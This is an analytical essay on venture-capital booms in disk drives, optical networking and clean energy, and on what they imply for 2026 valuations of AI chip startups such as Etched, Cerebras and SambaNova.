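A Winchester disk drive is a sealed hard disk that stores data on spinning magnetic plates. These drives were used mostly with mainframes until falling costs made them practical for small computers. In 1979, analysts expected sales to computer makers to grow from $27 million in 1978 to $700 million in 1983. A year later they raised the forecast to $1.1 billion, according to the blog Novel Investor. Actual sales in 1983 were higher still, at $1.3 billion, according to *Short-Term America Revisited?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003), a review of booms and busts in venture capital.

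Venture capitalists funded 43 disk drive makers between 1977 and 1984. Gompers and Lerner, looking only at the early 1980s, count 19 companies and date two-thirds of the investments to 1982 and 1983, when the shares of listed computer hardware companies were soaring. Venture capitalists and others had invested more than $200 million in disk manufacturing, according to CNN Money (1985).

In mid-1983, the 12 venture-backed disk-drive makers with listed shares were together worth $5.4 billion, about 54 times their combined yearly profit of roughly $100 million. A quarter of that profit was interest income, so they were valued at 72 times what they earned from their actual business. By the end of 1984, the 12 companies were worth $1.5 billion, a fall of 72 percent.

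The best-known study of the episode is Stevenson and Sahlman's *Capital Market Myopia*. They use the term for when investors ignore the combined effect of their separate decisions. "Viewed in isolation, each decision seems to make sense", they write, but together the decisions lead to disaster.

Suppose each of the 43 companies planned to win a tenth of the 1983 market, or $130 million in sales. Together they would have needed $5.6 billion in sales, more than four times what the industry sold, yet a fund that read only one of these plans could reasonably find it convincing. A fund can account for the competing companies by valuing the whole industry first. If all the drive makers will eventually be worth $5 billion, and five of 43 equally promising startups will divide that value, each startup is worth about $116 million today. An investor who pays $300 million for one of them is overpaying,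 even though a winner would be worth $1 billion.

Stevenson and Sahlman estimated that the whole disk drive industry was worth roughly $5 billion in 1983, a figure Novel Investor calls generous. The stock market was paying more than that for 12 companies, in an industry that had over 70 competitors at its peak. They argue that investors could have found all the data they needed before prices collapsed, and that many relied on selling to a "greater fool" who would pay even more.

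Profits could disappoint even while demand continued. Each new company tried to stand out with a new feature or technology, and the others had to match it, which raised the cost of research and production. Customers were also unreliable, because many computer makers were young companies themselves. Some drive makers avoided the biggest orders. James Patterson, co-founder of Quantum, told CNN Money that his company wanted to make money over several years, "not just for the six months of an IBM contract". Quantum spread its sales across many customers instead.

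Many drive makers could have failed even if investors had been sensible. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes research on 46 products, including cars, televisions and penicillin, that reached the market well before a formal venture capital industry existed. In almost every case, many companies entered and most of them later left. Nobody knows at first which version of a new product customers will prefer, so companies try different ones, and those with the wrong version leave when a standard design emerges. This explains why dozens of drive makers failed, but not why investors valued 12 of them, together, at more than the whole industry could plausibly be worth.

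Disk drives went on to succeed as a technology. Annual shipments passed 600 million in 2010, according to the Computer History Museum's *1996*, a page about the industry's growth. The number of makers peaked at over 90 in 1985, after share prices had collapsed, and fell below 20 by the end of the century. *Capital Market Excesses and Competitive Strength* (Bygrave, Lange and colleagues, 2000), a follow-up to the original study, reports that few of the startups survived, but those that did came to dominate the world market together with IBM. An investor could have lost most of her money despite being right about the product, the sales forecast and the strength of American companies.

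Survival didn't guarantee lasting profits either. Of the five largest drive makers in 1996, only Seagate and WD were still in business by 2015, and the industry's revenue in 2014 was about the same as in 1996. *The Perils of Storage Start-ups* (Shread, 2003) reports that the venture firm Crescendo Ventures examined 456 storage startups over 34 years, not all of them drive makers, and found that 70 percent had failed. The other 30 percent earned only 60 percent of the return that venture investors needed.

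### Optical networking

Optical networks carry data as pulses of light through glass fiber. In the late 1990s, engineers learned to send many colors of light through one fiber, each carrying its own stream of data. Internet traffic was growing quickly at the time. Telecommunications companies received 17 percent of all US venture money in 1999, and Internet companies another 39 percent, according to Gompers and Lerner.

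Investors in three companies fared very differently. Cerent made equipment that moved phone and data traffic across fiber networks. In August 1999, when Cerent had sold little equipment, Cisco agreed to buy it for about $6.9 billion in Cisco shares. Cisco's share price more than doubled by March 2000, but by April 2001 it was less than half its level when the companies announced the deal. Cerent's investors did very well if they sold early.

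Corvis went public in July 2000, before it had reported any revenue. It raised about $1.1 billion by selling shares at $36 each, and its market value was nearly $30 billion at the end of the first day. Two years later the shares traded below $1, and investors who had bought at the IPO price and held on had lost almost all their money. The IPO money kept the company going for years, and it eventually bought the long-distance network of Broadwing, one of its customers.

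Procket Networks, which built Internet routers around its own chips, stayed private. It raised more than $250 million and was at one point valued above $1 billion. In 2004 Cisco bought its assets for $89 million. Because that was less than investors had put in, standard 1X liquidation preferences would have left founders and employees with nothing for their common stock.

Borrowed money paid for much of this equipment. New phone companies borrowed heavily to build networks, expecting traffic to fill them soon. When banks and bond investors hesitated, equipment makers lent their customers the money. In 2000, Lucent, one of the largest makers, had about $8 billion in loan commitments and guarantees for its customers.

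Such loans make sales look better than they are. Suppose an equipment maker lends a phone company $100 million, and the phone company uses it to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make. The equipment maker reports $100 million in revenue and $40 million in profit, but has spent $60 million and so far received no cash. If the phone company then fails and repays only a fifth of the loan, the $40 million profit becomes a $40 million loss.

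From late 2000, lenders became unwilling to finance more networks, and equipment orders fell sharply. The phone company Winstar, to which Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Startups like Corvis and Procket suffered even if they had lent nothing, because the same phone companies were their potential customers. Phone companies also had so much unused fiber that they could carry growing traffic for years without ordering much more equipment.

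The fiber stayed in the ground and later carried the traffic that investors had expected. Buyers who acquired the networks out of bankruptcy paid a small fraction of the construction cost, and Internet users got cheaper data. Most of the original investors who gained had sold before the collapse. Janeway and colleagues cite research showing that venture funds' payouts to their investors and managers rose from under $4 billion in the third quarter of 1999 to over $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000. The same research links the timing of the collapse to the end of lock-ups, the periods after an IPO when insiders may not sell their shares.

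### Clean energy

Of the three booms, clean energy most resembles AI chips in how much money a company needed before it could sell anything. In 2006, venture investors put a then-record $123 million into the first rounds of 16 new companies, according to the Clean Energy Trust. Two years later they put nearly $1 billion into more than 100. They were counting on high oil prices and government support for cleaner alternatives.

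According to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017), venture firms spent more than $25 billion on clean energy startups from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half. After 2009, investors funded barely 25 new clean energy companies a year. Most of the money must have gone into later rounds, when the companies were building plants and trying to reach volume production.

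A bad period for all startups can't explain these losses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech* describes a comparison of every clean energy, software and medical technology company that received its first venture round between 2006 and 2011. Greentech Media reported that clean energy companies failed much more often than the others and returned much less, although all three groups went through the 2008 financial crisis.

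This is partly because investors in a factory-based business learn late whether it works. Suppose two startups each have a 20 percent chance of becoming worth $500 million, so each is worth $100 million on average before costs.

| | Software company | Maker of a new solar cell |
|---|---|---|
| First test | $5m for a product customers can try | $5m for a laboratory sample |
| Chance of passing | 20% | 50% |
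| Cost of the next stage | $50m to expand | $200m for a factory |
| Chance of success after that | 100% | 40% |
| Average total cost | $15m | $105m |

The software investor abandons four out of five such projects after spending $5 million. The solar investor abandons only half at that stage, because a good laboratory sample doesn't prove that a factory can make the cells cheaply. The solar investment loses money on average, even though it has the same chance of success and the same payoff as the software investment.

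According to Janeway and colleagues, cloud computing became available in 2006 and let software startups rent computers in small amounts instead of buying them. Investors could therefore test more software companies for the same money, while a solar factory cost as much as before.

Clean energy companies also sold something that customers could already buy. Electricity from new solar panels is no more valuable than electricity from old ones, so a startup's panels have to produce it more cheaply, and established manufacturers keep cutting their costs while the startup builds its factory. Solyndra designed panels that needed no crystalline silicon when silicon was scarce and expensive. It raised about $1 billion from private investors and borrowed more than $500 million under a US government guarantee. Between 2008 and 2011, the price of silicon fell by more than 80%, ordinary panels became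 much cheaper, and Solyndra went bankrupt.

AI chip startups that avoid high-bandwidth memory are making a bet similar to Solyndra's. Their designs are attractive while that memory is scarce, and they would lose part of their advantage if memory makers built too many factories. But a chip that doesn't need the memory may also answer requests faster, which some customers would pay for at any memory price, whereas Solyndra had little comparable to offer.

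An AI chip startup falls between the two companies in the table. It doesn't have to build a factory, since TSMC and others make its chips, but investors must pay for the design and the tape-out before anyone can test the product. The technology behind the clean energy boom later did well, as fiber and disk drives did. The falling panel prices that ruined companies like Solyndra made solar power spread around the world.

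### Do hot markets fund worse companies?

Three cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't show how a typical investment in a boom turns out. Studies that cover many industries, in both good and bad years, are better evidence.

Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, found that inflows to venture funds raised the prices of venture investments, even after controlling for the companies' characteristics and stock market prices. Because good opportunities both attract money and justify high prices, Gompers and Lerner used inflows to buyout funds, which invest in established companies, to isolate the effect of the money. Pension funds and endowments often increase both kinds of investment together, so inflows to buyout funds can reflect changes in the supply of money that have little to do with startups' prospects. The effect remained after this correction and was greatest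 in the states with the most venture capital activity. Price changes didn't appear to be related to how well the companies eventually did, which suggests that investors were competing for a limited number of attractive companies.

The supply of money can overshoot for mechanical reasons too. Many institutions keep a fixed percentage of their portfolio in venture capital, as Gompers and Lerner explain in their 2003 review. An endowment with $10 billion and a 5 percent target holds $500 million in venture funds. If a rising stock market increases the endowment to $14 billion, its target becomes $700 million, even if startups are no better than before. The money arrives slowly, since funds raise capital only every few years, and may keep arriving after conditions have worsened. Commitments to venture funds kept rising for two years after the stock market crash of 1987.

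Funds with more money often make larger investments rather than more of them, because their partners have time for only so many companies. This means they pay more up front, which weakens the control investors get from paying in stages and delays the test of whether anyone wants the product. Advisor Perspectives (2025), in a column about OpenAI, gives the example of the Segway scooter. More capital for the Segway would have been wasted, because most people preferred walking, and the company could learn this only by trying to sell the scooter.

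Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested whether hot markets fund worse companies or riskier ones. Both would produce more failures, but riskier companies should also produce bigger successes. They used data on 12,285 US startups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. For each startup, they counted how many others received first funding in the same quarter.

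| Startup first funded in | A quieter quarter (25th percentile) | A busier quarter (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of bankruptcy | 20% | 35% |
| Valuation at IPO, if it went public | About $310m on average | About $54m higher |

The comparison accounts for each startup's industry, location and age, and, for those that went public, revenue and IPO year. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the Internet bubble. Startups from busy quarters that went public had also filed more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often, so their higher valuations did not merely reflect excited stock markets. The researchers used buyout fundraising much as Gompers and Lerner did, and found that extra money itself seemed to lead investors to back riskier startups. This fits their theory of financing risk, which holds that investors can afford to experiment when others are likely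 to fund the next stage.

The larger successes don't necessarily make up for the failures. An extra $54 million per IPO is an increase of about 17 percent. According to separate research that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite, about 13 percent of venture-backed startups reached an IPO. If a hot market lowered that figure to 11 percent, the drop would cancel out the higher valuations. Investors would then lose from any increase in the price they paid for their shares, and research by Gompers and Lerner suggests that prices do rise.

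Experienced investors had more failures in hot markets, but also bigger successes. Less experienced investors had a similar increase in failures, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found no clear evidence that their successes were bigger. The researchers think that probably only the experienced investors made money on these riskier investments, though they lacked the data to calculate returns.

These results apply better to a new chip designer than to Etched's August round. The study classifies startups by when they received their first funding, when investors can still abandon the company at little cost. Unconventional AI's $475 million seed round is within its scope, although its investors risked far more than early investors usually do. Investors buying into Etched at $21 billion are paying for a company that others chose years earlier, and even a successful IPO at twice the usual size would leave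 them with a large loss.

A boom can benefit society more than it benefits investors. Gompers and Lerner examined patents in 20 manufacturing industries between 1965 and 1992. In the most overheated 1 percent of cases, each dollar of venture capital had about 15 percent less effect on patenting than at other times. That loss is surprisingly small, since investors in a boom often fund several companies that do the same research and compete for the same engineers. But the data end before the 1998 to 2000 boom, when the waste may have been greater.

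### Where AI chips are different

As in the disk drive boom, many AI chip startups are now pursuing the same opportunity, in this case inference. If they all plan to become the main alternative to Nvidia, most of their plans will fail, even if each looks convincing by itself.

But the startups are much smaller compared with their market. The latest headline valuations of Etched, SambaNova, Tenstorrent, Olix and FuriosaAI add up to about $44 billion. On the assumptions that gave $10.5 billion for Etched, the five companies would together need about $22 billion in yearly revenue, however it was split among them. That is about a tenth of Nvidia's sales rate in late 2025. In 1983, by contrast, the stock market valued 12 drive makers at more than their entire industry could justify.

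The total would be higher if it included Nvidia and the dozens of other AI chip startups. Nvidia's shareholders are also paying for future sales, as are cloud companies that spend billions on their own chips. If Nvidia's investors expect it to keep nearly all of its customers while the startups' investors expect the startups to take many of them, somebody is overpaying. Stevenson and Sahlman made the same point, but here the mistake could be mostly in Nvidia's price.

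Buyers' finances are the most important difference from optical networking.

| | Main customers | Where their money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Disk drives | Computer makers | Computer sales and stock market investors |
| Optical networking | Phone companies | Largely bonds, bank loans and loans from suppliers |
| Clean energy | Utilities and owners of buildings | Energy bills, project loans and subsidies |
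| AI chips | Cloud companies, AI developers and trading firms | Profits at the largest buyers, investors' money at many AI developers |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had large profits before they began buying AI chips in quantity. Companies that pay from profits can keep buying when lenders become nervous, which the phone companies of 2001 could not do. Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan Asset Management calculated that AI-related stocks had accounted for 80 percent of earnings growth in the S&P 500 since November 2022, Fortune (2025) reported. This somewhat overstates the customers' strength, because AI-related stocks include chip suppliers like Nvidia, whose profits come from other companies' spending. The same stocks accounted for 90 percent of the growth in capital spending, so the market depends on a few companies, which could decide they have enough chips even if they can afford more.

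Startups are more likely to win orders from AI developers than from cloud companies with their own chips, but many AI developers rely on investors for money. These developers resemble the phone companies more closely than the cloud companies do, although they have raised much of their money by selling shares rather than borrowing, so they don't have to repay that part.

Janeway and colleagues describe a study of 58 technologies over 150 years, in which speculative bubbles tended to need small individual investors, uncertainty and a widely shared story about the future. Disk drive and optical companies sold shares to such investors early, and Corvis did so before it had any revenue. Most AI chip startups have stayed private, so if valuations fell, professional funds would bear most of the first losses, which might not appear until a new funding round years later.

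In 2000 Lucent lent money to the companies that bought its equipment, which meant it could report revenue it might never collect. Loans between suppliers and customers have returned, but in the largest known one in AI chips, the customer is the lender. OpenAI lent its supplier Cerebras $1 billion in 2026, which gave Cerebras cash to build systems. In exchange, much of Cerebras's future now depends on one customer, which must itself keep raising money.

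## Have AI chip valuations held so far?

Most of the best-known AI chip startups of 2021 are worth more today than they were then. But people who bought Cerebras shares at its IPO in May 2026 and held them had lost more than a third of their money by the start of December. Earlier investors paid less, but they had to choose companies that could survive until they had customers.

### The startups of 2021

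| Company | Valuation or money raised by about 2021 | What happened next | Latest price or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | $2.8bn valuation | SoftBank bought it in 2024 | About $600m, according to press reports |
| Wave Computing | Over $200m raised | Bankruptcy in April 2020 | Gave up its AI chips |
| Mythic | About $165m raised | Ran out of cash in November 2022 | $13m in 2023, $125m in 2025 |
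| SambaNova | $5bn valuation | Valuation fell by more than half | $11bn valuation in July 2026 |
| Cerebras | $4bn valuation | IPO in May 2026 at $185 a share | About $117 a share on 1 December |

Graphcore, a British company, had a working chip but very few sales. Its 2022 accounts show revenue of $2.7 million and a loss of about $205 million. Investors had put in roughly $700 million, so a sale at $600 million would have returned them at most 86 cents per dollar. Under standard 1X liquidation preferences, founders and employees would have received nothing for their common stock.

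Wave Computing failed before the 2021 boom. It had bought MIPS, an older processor-design business, and emerged from bankruptcy under that name. Mythic ran out of cash the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The demand that followed might not have saved it, because its chips were meant for devices such as cameras and robots.

The table makes the industry look worse than it was, because it leaves out Groq and Tenstorrent, which both reached valuations of about $1 billion in 2021. Groq's shareholders later received cash at a $20 billion valuation, and Tenstorrent's valuation is now $6.2 billion. With those two included, four of the five companies with known valuations of at least $1 billion later reached higher ones. Part of each increase is money that new investors put in.

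Other companies are missing too, including Habana Labs, which Intel bought for about $2 billion in 2019, China's Cambricon, which listed its shares in 2020, and Untether AI, a Canadian startup that closed in 2025. Startups that shut down before becoming well known are the easiest to overlook, so any list of familiar names probably overstates how well investors did.

Timing explains much of the difference between the winners and Graphcore. Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, when "the market wasn't ready", its founders write in their prospectus letter (Cerebras, 2026). They add that their bets on special-purpose chips "turned out to be right". Graphcore's investors made much the same bet on demand and still lost money. The investors of 2021 were right that AI would need far more computing power, but the companies they backed needed enough cash to last several years until that demand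 arrived.

### Cerebras before its IPO

Cerebras raised $250 million in 2021 at a valuation of just over $4 billion, and $1.1 billion in September 2025 at $8.1 billion. Less than five months later, Cerebras (2026) announced another $1 billion at a post-money valuation of about $23 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global. If the company issued no other shares between the last two rounds, its share price rose about 2.7-fold, a larger increase than either of Etched's.

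Cerebras first filed for an IPO in September 2024 and withdrew about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026). Investors had worried about the company's dependence on G42, and the US government had reviewed the security risks of that partnership without finding wrongdoing. The delay benefited existing shareholders, because Cerebras gained OpenAI as a customer and then listed when investors were enthusiastic about chip companies. Shares in Intel, AMD and Micron had each risen by more than 80 percent in the month before the IPO.

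On 4 May 2026, Cerebras offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. A week later it offered 30 million at $150 to $160, and it sold them at $185. Trading opened on 14 May at $350. The shares closed that day at $311.07, giving Cerebras a market value of $67 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026).

The 30 million shares were only about a seventh of the company's total. As in Etched's private rounds, buyers of a small part of the company set the price for all of it.

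### What the February investors paid

At its IPO price of $185 a share, Cerebras was worth about $40 billion counting only existing shares, or $56.4 billion on a fully diluted basis. Private valuations normally use the fully diluted count, so the gain for investors who bought at February's $23 billion valuation should be measured against the $56.4 billion.

The fully diluted valuation also allows an estimate of the February share price:

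- fully diluted shares at the IPO = $56.4bn ÷ $185 = 305m
- shares without the 30m sold in the IPO = 275m
- February share price = $23bn ÷ 275m = $84

The price would be about $95 if the IPO figure included OpenAI's warrant for 33.4 million shares and the February figure didn't. Options that Cerebras granted between February and May would also raise the estimate a little.

The venture firm Benchmark's returns are a rough guide to how Cerebras's earliest investors did. Benchmark invested $268 million over several rounds, and its stake was worth about $3.2 billion at the IPO price, according to Bloomberg's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). It therefore paid an average of about $15.50 a share. That average includes shares bought in February, so its first shares must have cost much less.

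| Buyer | Price per share | Value per $1 invested, first-day close | Value per $1 invested, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, average of all rounds | $15.50 | $20.07 | $7.53 |
| February 2026 investors | $84 to $95 | $3.27 to $3.70 | $1.23 to $1.39 |
| IPO buyers | $185 | $1.68 | $0.63 |
| Buyers at the first-day close | $311.07 | $1.00 | $0.38 |
| Buyers at the opening price | $350 | $0.89 | $0.33 |

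The February investors probably couldn't have sold at the first-day price. If all their shares were under the usual 180-day lock-up, they had to wait until about 10 November to sell. The next day the shares closed about 45 percent below the IPO price and 74 percent below their first-day record, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). At that price, a February investor had made about 7 to 21 percent, whereas she would have more than tripled her money at the first-day price.

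### Why Cerebras's shares fell

Cerebras's business grew while its share price fell. 24/7 Wall St. reported that third-quarter revenue rose 55 percent from a year earlier to $211 million, and that the company raised its forecast for 2026 adjusted revenue to between $940 million and $960 million. Chief executive Andrew Feldman said he expected revenue to triple in 2027.

Hardware revenue fell by 29 percent to $69 million, although cloud revenue more than tripled. The loss was $0.67 a share, when analysts had expected a loss of $0.14. As in the first half of the year, most of the loss came from stock-based compensation, which totaled $155 million.

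Cerebras has fallen by almost two-thirds since its first day of trading, mainly because investors now pay less for each dollar of revenue. These results can't explain a fall that large. The first-day market value was about 71 times the adjusted revenue that Cerebras now forecasts for 2026. On 30 November, it was $24.2 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership*, 2026), or about 25 times that revenue. Even the lower ratio is high and makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

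The next day's partnership with Nvidia, which NVIDIA (2026) described as a multiyear collaboration on AI agents, improved the outlook. Nvidia's processors will read the user's request and Cerebras's systems will generate the answer, so a customer could buy from both companies instead of choosing between them. Cerebras's shares had closed at $99.56 on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026). On 1 December they rose by about 26 percent during trading and closed 17.29 percent higher, according to the Chinese business news report *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (Yicai, 2026), which implies a closing price of about $116.77.

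### SambaNova's recovery

SambaNova raised $676 million at a valuation of about $5 billion in April 2021, in a round led by SoftBank's second Vision Fund. Four years later it cut about 15 percent of its staff and shifted its focus from training to inference. In late 2025 the press reported that Intel was in talks to buy the company, but they didn't complete a deal.

SambaNova instead raised $350 million in February 2026 and introduced a new inference chip, the SN50. In July it announced a $1 billion round at an $11 billion valuation. Deutscher reported that the investment firm General Atlantic led the round and that more than a dozen others took part, including Intel's venture arm. SambaNova called this a "first close" in its announcement, so some of the money may have arrived later.

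The valuation had risen about fivefold from roughly $2.2 billion in February. This could be because the company had improved or because investors had become willing to pay more for any company like it.

The SN50 is the most visible improvement. It combines fast memory beside its processing circuits with high-bandwidth memory for the model in use and cheaper memory for other models. By SambaNova's own account, the chip can switch between models in milliseconds and process more than three times as much as Nvidia's B200, but Nvidia is already preparing a newer generation, Vera Rubin. More importantly, the February investors already knew about the SN50, so its existence can't explain a fivefold increase in valuation after its launch, though it may have found customers between February and July.

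The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks listed chip companies, more than doubled between the end of 2025 and its record on 22 June, according to figures in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). Cerebras is a closer comparison for SambaNova because it also sells inference systems. Cerebras's share price rose between 3.3-fold and 3.7-fold from its February round to its first day of trading. SambaNova's valuation, excluding the new money, rose about 4.5-fold between its February and July rounds. If SambaNova would otherwise have matched Cerebras's rise, factors specific to the company would explain only a further 20 to 40 percent increase.

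This is a rough comparison of two companies, and Cerebras's first-day price was unusually high. But it suggests that most of SambaNova's recovery came from a rise in the market, so much of it could be lost if the market falls.

SambaNova's 2021 investors have also gained less than the rise in valuation from $5 billion to $11 billion suggests, because the company issued many new shares in between. If the February valuation was $2.2 billion post-money and there were no other share sales, the July share price was about 1.7 times the 2021 price. That is a paper return of around 10 percent a year for investors who came close to a large loss. Anti-dilution protection might have raised that return slightly.

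### The fall in chip shares

| Date | PHLX Semiconductor Index | Compared with the June record |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | −52% |
| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | Record close |
| End of September | 12,629 | −14% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | −27% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | −36% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | −36% |

The index fell by 15 percent in October and another 12 percent in November, the first time since 2008 that it had lost more than 10 percent two months in a row. Its steepest one-day falls included 12 percent on 5 November and 11 percent on 20 November. An investor who had bought at the end of 2025 was still about 32 percent ahead on 4 December.

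Several of the causes were specific to individual companies. Intel's shares were down 28 percent by late morning on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). In November, Nvidia named an interim chief executive and faced questions about export controls. Its shares fell 25 percent that month, while Broadcom's fell less than 1 percent. Later that month, chip shares soared after a chief executive, probably Nvidia's Jensen Huang, was reinstated, but they lost most of the gain the next day, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (2026).

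Trouble at Nvidia might help a startup that competes with it, but weak demand from AI developers would not. On 4 December the SOX chip index fell 6.4 percent as the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, almost 20 percent below the company's internal target. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that revenue from AI software pays for the data centers that buy the chips. This connection is especially direct for Cerebras, because most of its contracted work is for OpenAI.

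### What private investors did meanwhile

Private funding continued throughout this period. The index lost 20.6 percent in July, its worst month of the year, yet SambaNova and Etched announced much higher valuations that month, and Etched's doubled again in August. Tenstorrent and FuriosaAI announced large rounds in October. By mid-November, the British startup Fractile had raised $720 million at a $7 billion valuation without a commercial chip. If that valuation is post-money, the investors bought about 10 percent of the company.

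These rounds are weaker evidence of confidence than they seem. Investors agree on a price weeks or months before the announcement, so a round announced in October may reflect what they thought in August or September. Backing out of that agreement would damage a fund's reputation with other founders, even if the contract allowed it.

Talks that began or continued during the fall are more informative. Axelera, a Dutch company whose chips run AI models in cameras, robots and drones, was in talks in late November to raise $400 million, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026). Axelera had closed a $250 million round nine months earlier. It had raised just over $450 million in shares, loans and grants since 2021, so the new round would almost double the total.

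The report appeared on 24 November, the day the chip index fell 7.9 percent. Investors were evidently still willing to discuss a large round, but the talks could fail, and the report gives no valuation. Axelera is a safer investment than Fractile in one respect, because it said in February that it had shipped products to its 500th customer. It was also seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in European Union grants, which would let it sell fewer shares if investors offered a low price.

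Public reports undercount funding rounds that go badly, because a company that fails to find investors, cuts the size of its round or postpones it has no duty to tell anyone. The rounds that make the news are therefore mostly successful, even in a falling market.

### Why private prices lag

A listed company's share price updates every few seconds, but a private company gets a new price only when somebody buys its shares, and its managers usually choose when that happens. If similar companies have lost value, a startup with plenty of cash can delay its next funding round.

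Suppose five AI chip startups are each valued at $5 billion, and a fall in the market cuts four of them to $3.5 billion. The fifth has just won a large contract and is worth $7 billion.

| | Before the fall | True value afterwards | Latest headline valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four startups that wait | $20bn | $14bn | $20bn |
| One startup that raises money | $5bn | $7bn | $7bn |
| Total | $25bn | $21bn | $27bn |

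The startups have lost 16 percent of their combined value, but their headline valuations have risen by 8 percent. This happened without any lies or mistakes, because only the successful company sold shares and the others kept their old headline valuations.

Funds are supposed to correct for this when they value their holdings, but they have to judge how much to subtract, and managers about to raise their next fund have a reason to subtract little. Sales of existing shares by employees and early investors provide information sooner, but companies can often block them, and the amounts sold may be too small to prove much.

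A startup that raised enough money in August 2026 to last two years could wait until early 2028 to raise more, unless a respin or a large memory order uses up its cash sooner.

Some of the delay is reasonable. Cerebras gained 17 percent in one day in December, and the chip index lost 12 percent in one day in November. The long-term value of chip companies probably doesn't change that quickly, so private investors may avoid some errors by ignoring daily prices. Ignoring a 36 percent fall that has lasted for weeks is harder to defend.

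### Lower share prices and the summer rounds

Between the end of September and 4 December, the chip index fell 26 percent. On 1 December, Cerebras's shares were 37 percent below their IPO price. The next table applies each decline to three companies whose latest known valuations date from summer 2026. The table is an illustration, since a startup can do better or worse than the market.

| Company | Summer valuation | After a 26% fall | After a 37% fall | Previous valuation |
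|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etched | $21.0bn | $15.5bn | $13.2bn | $10.3bn |
| SambaNova | $11.0bn | $8.1bn | $6.9bn | About $2.2bn |
| Olix | $3.3bn | $2.4bn | $2.1bn | About $1.1bn |

At these prices, all three companies would still be worth more than before their summer rounds. A new round would be a down round for the latest investors but not for earlier ones. Etched's valuation would have to fall by about half before its July investors lost money.

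New investors will probably compare each company directly with Cerebras, a comparison that is less favorable to Etched. At the 1 December price, Cerebras had a fully diluted value of about $36 billion and $26.1 billion of contracted work, or about $1.40 of value for each dollar of contracts. Etched's August valuation was up to $21 for each dollar of contracts it had announced. Etched would need about $15 billion in contracts to match Cerebras's ratio.

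Etched may have signed more contracts since August, and Cerebras's contracts are risky because so many depend on OpenAI. Contracts also differ in length and profitability. But these differences would have to be very large to close a gap of about 15 times. Investors had little public information for this comparison before the IPO, but now they can make it every day.

The earlier estimate that Etched would need $10.5 billion in yearly revenue to triple the August investors' money assumed that investors would eventually pay 30 times its yearly profit. At the end of November, they were paying less for established chip companies, about 25 times expected profit for AMD and less than 10 times for Nvidia, according to BNN Bloomberg. If investors valued Etched like AMD, it would need about $12.5 billion in yearly revenue to produce the same return. If they valued it like Nvidia, it would need $32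 billion, before allowing for the chance of failure.

Nvidia's ratio may be temporarily low because of its problems in November. Cerebras's was 53, so investors will still pay much more for a company they expect to grow quickly. But a low ratio can also mean that investors doubt Nvidia's profits will last. If the reason is cheaper chips from competitors, some startups will benefit, though at lower margins than Nvidia earns today. If customers are about to buy fewer chips, the startups will lose sales too, and they have much less cash than Nvidia.
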